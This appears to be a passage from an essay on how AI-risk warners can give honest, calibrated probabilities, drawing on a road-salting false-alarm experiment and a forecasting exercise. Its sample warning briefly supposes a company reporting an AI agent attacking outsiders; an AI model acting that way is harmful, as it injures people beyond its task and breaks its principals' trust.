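There is some evidence that people use probabilities well. In an experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads using forecasts and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but participants who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

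The probabilities a warner gives have to be honest, which is hard even for people who try. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked his readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. Many gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. A warner who feels 80% sure of a milestone should probably say 60% or 70%, or allow another year. Forecasting several milestones is also better than forecasting one. If the warner gives each of three milestones an 80% chance and the sceptic gives each 20%, a reader who began evenly split between them would still be 80% confident in the warner after two were met and one was missed.

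A warning that followed all this advice might read: "I put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by the end of 2036 at 10%, so I expect it won't happen. I am 70% sure that by the end of 2027 AI agents will complete four-fifths of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 60% sure that a company will report another agent attacking outsiders. If neither happens, I will lower my estimate."

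That is longer and duller than Coxon's thread, and would probably have had far fewer readers. It could even make some people less worried, if their own estimate was already above 10%, as the average was in the AI Impacts poll. An advocate who thinks the next two years will decide everything may accept losing credibility in 2030 in order to be heard now, but one who expects to give warnings for another twenty years has more reason to choose the duller version.
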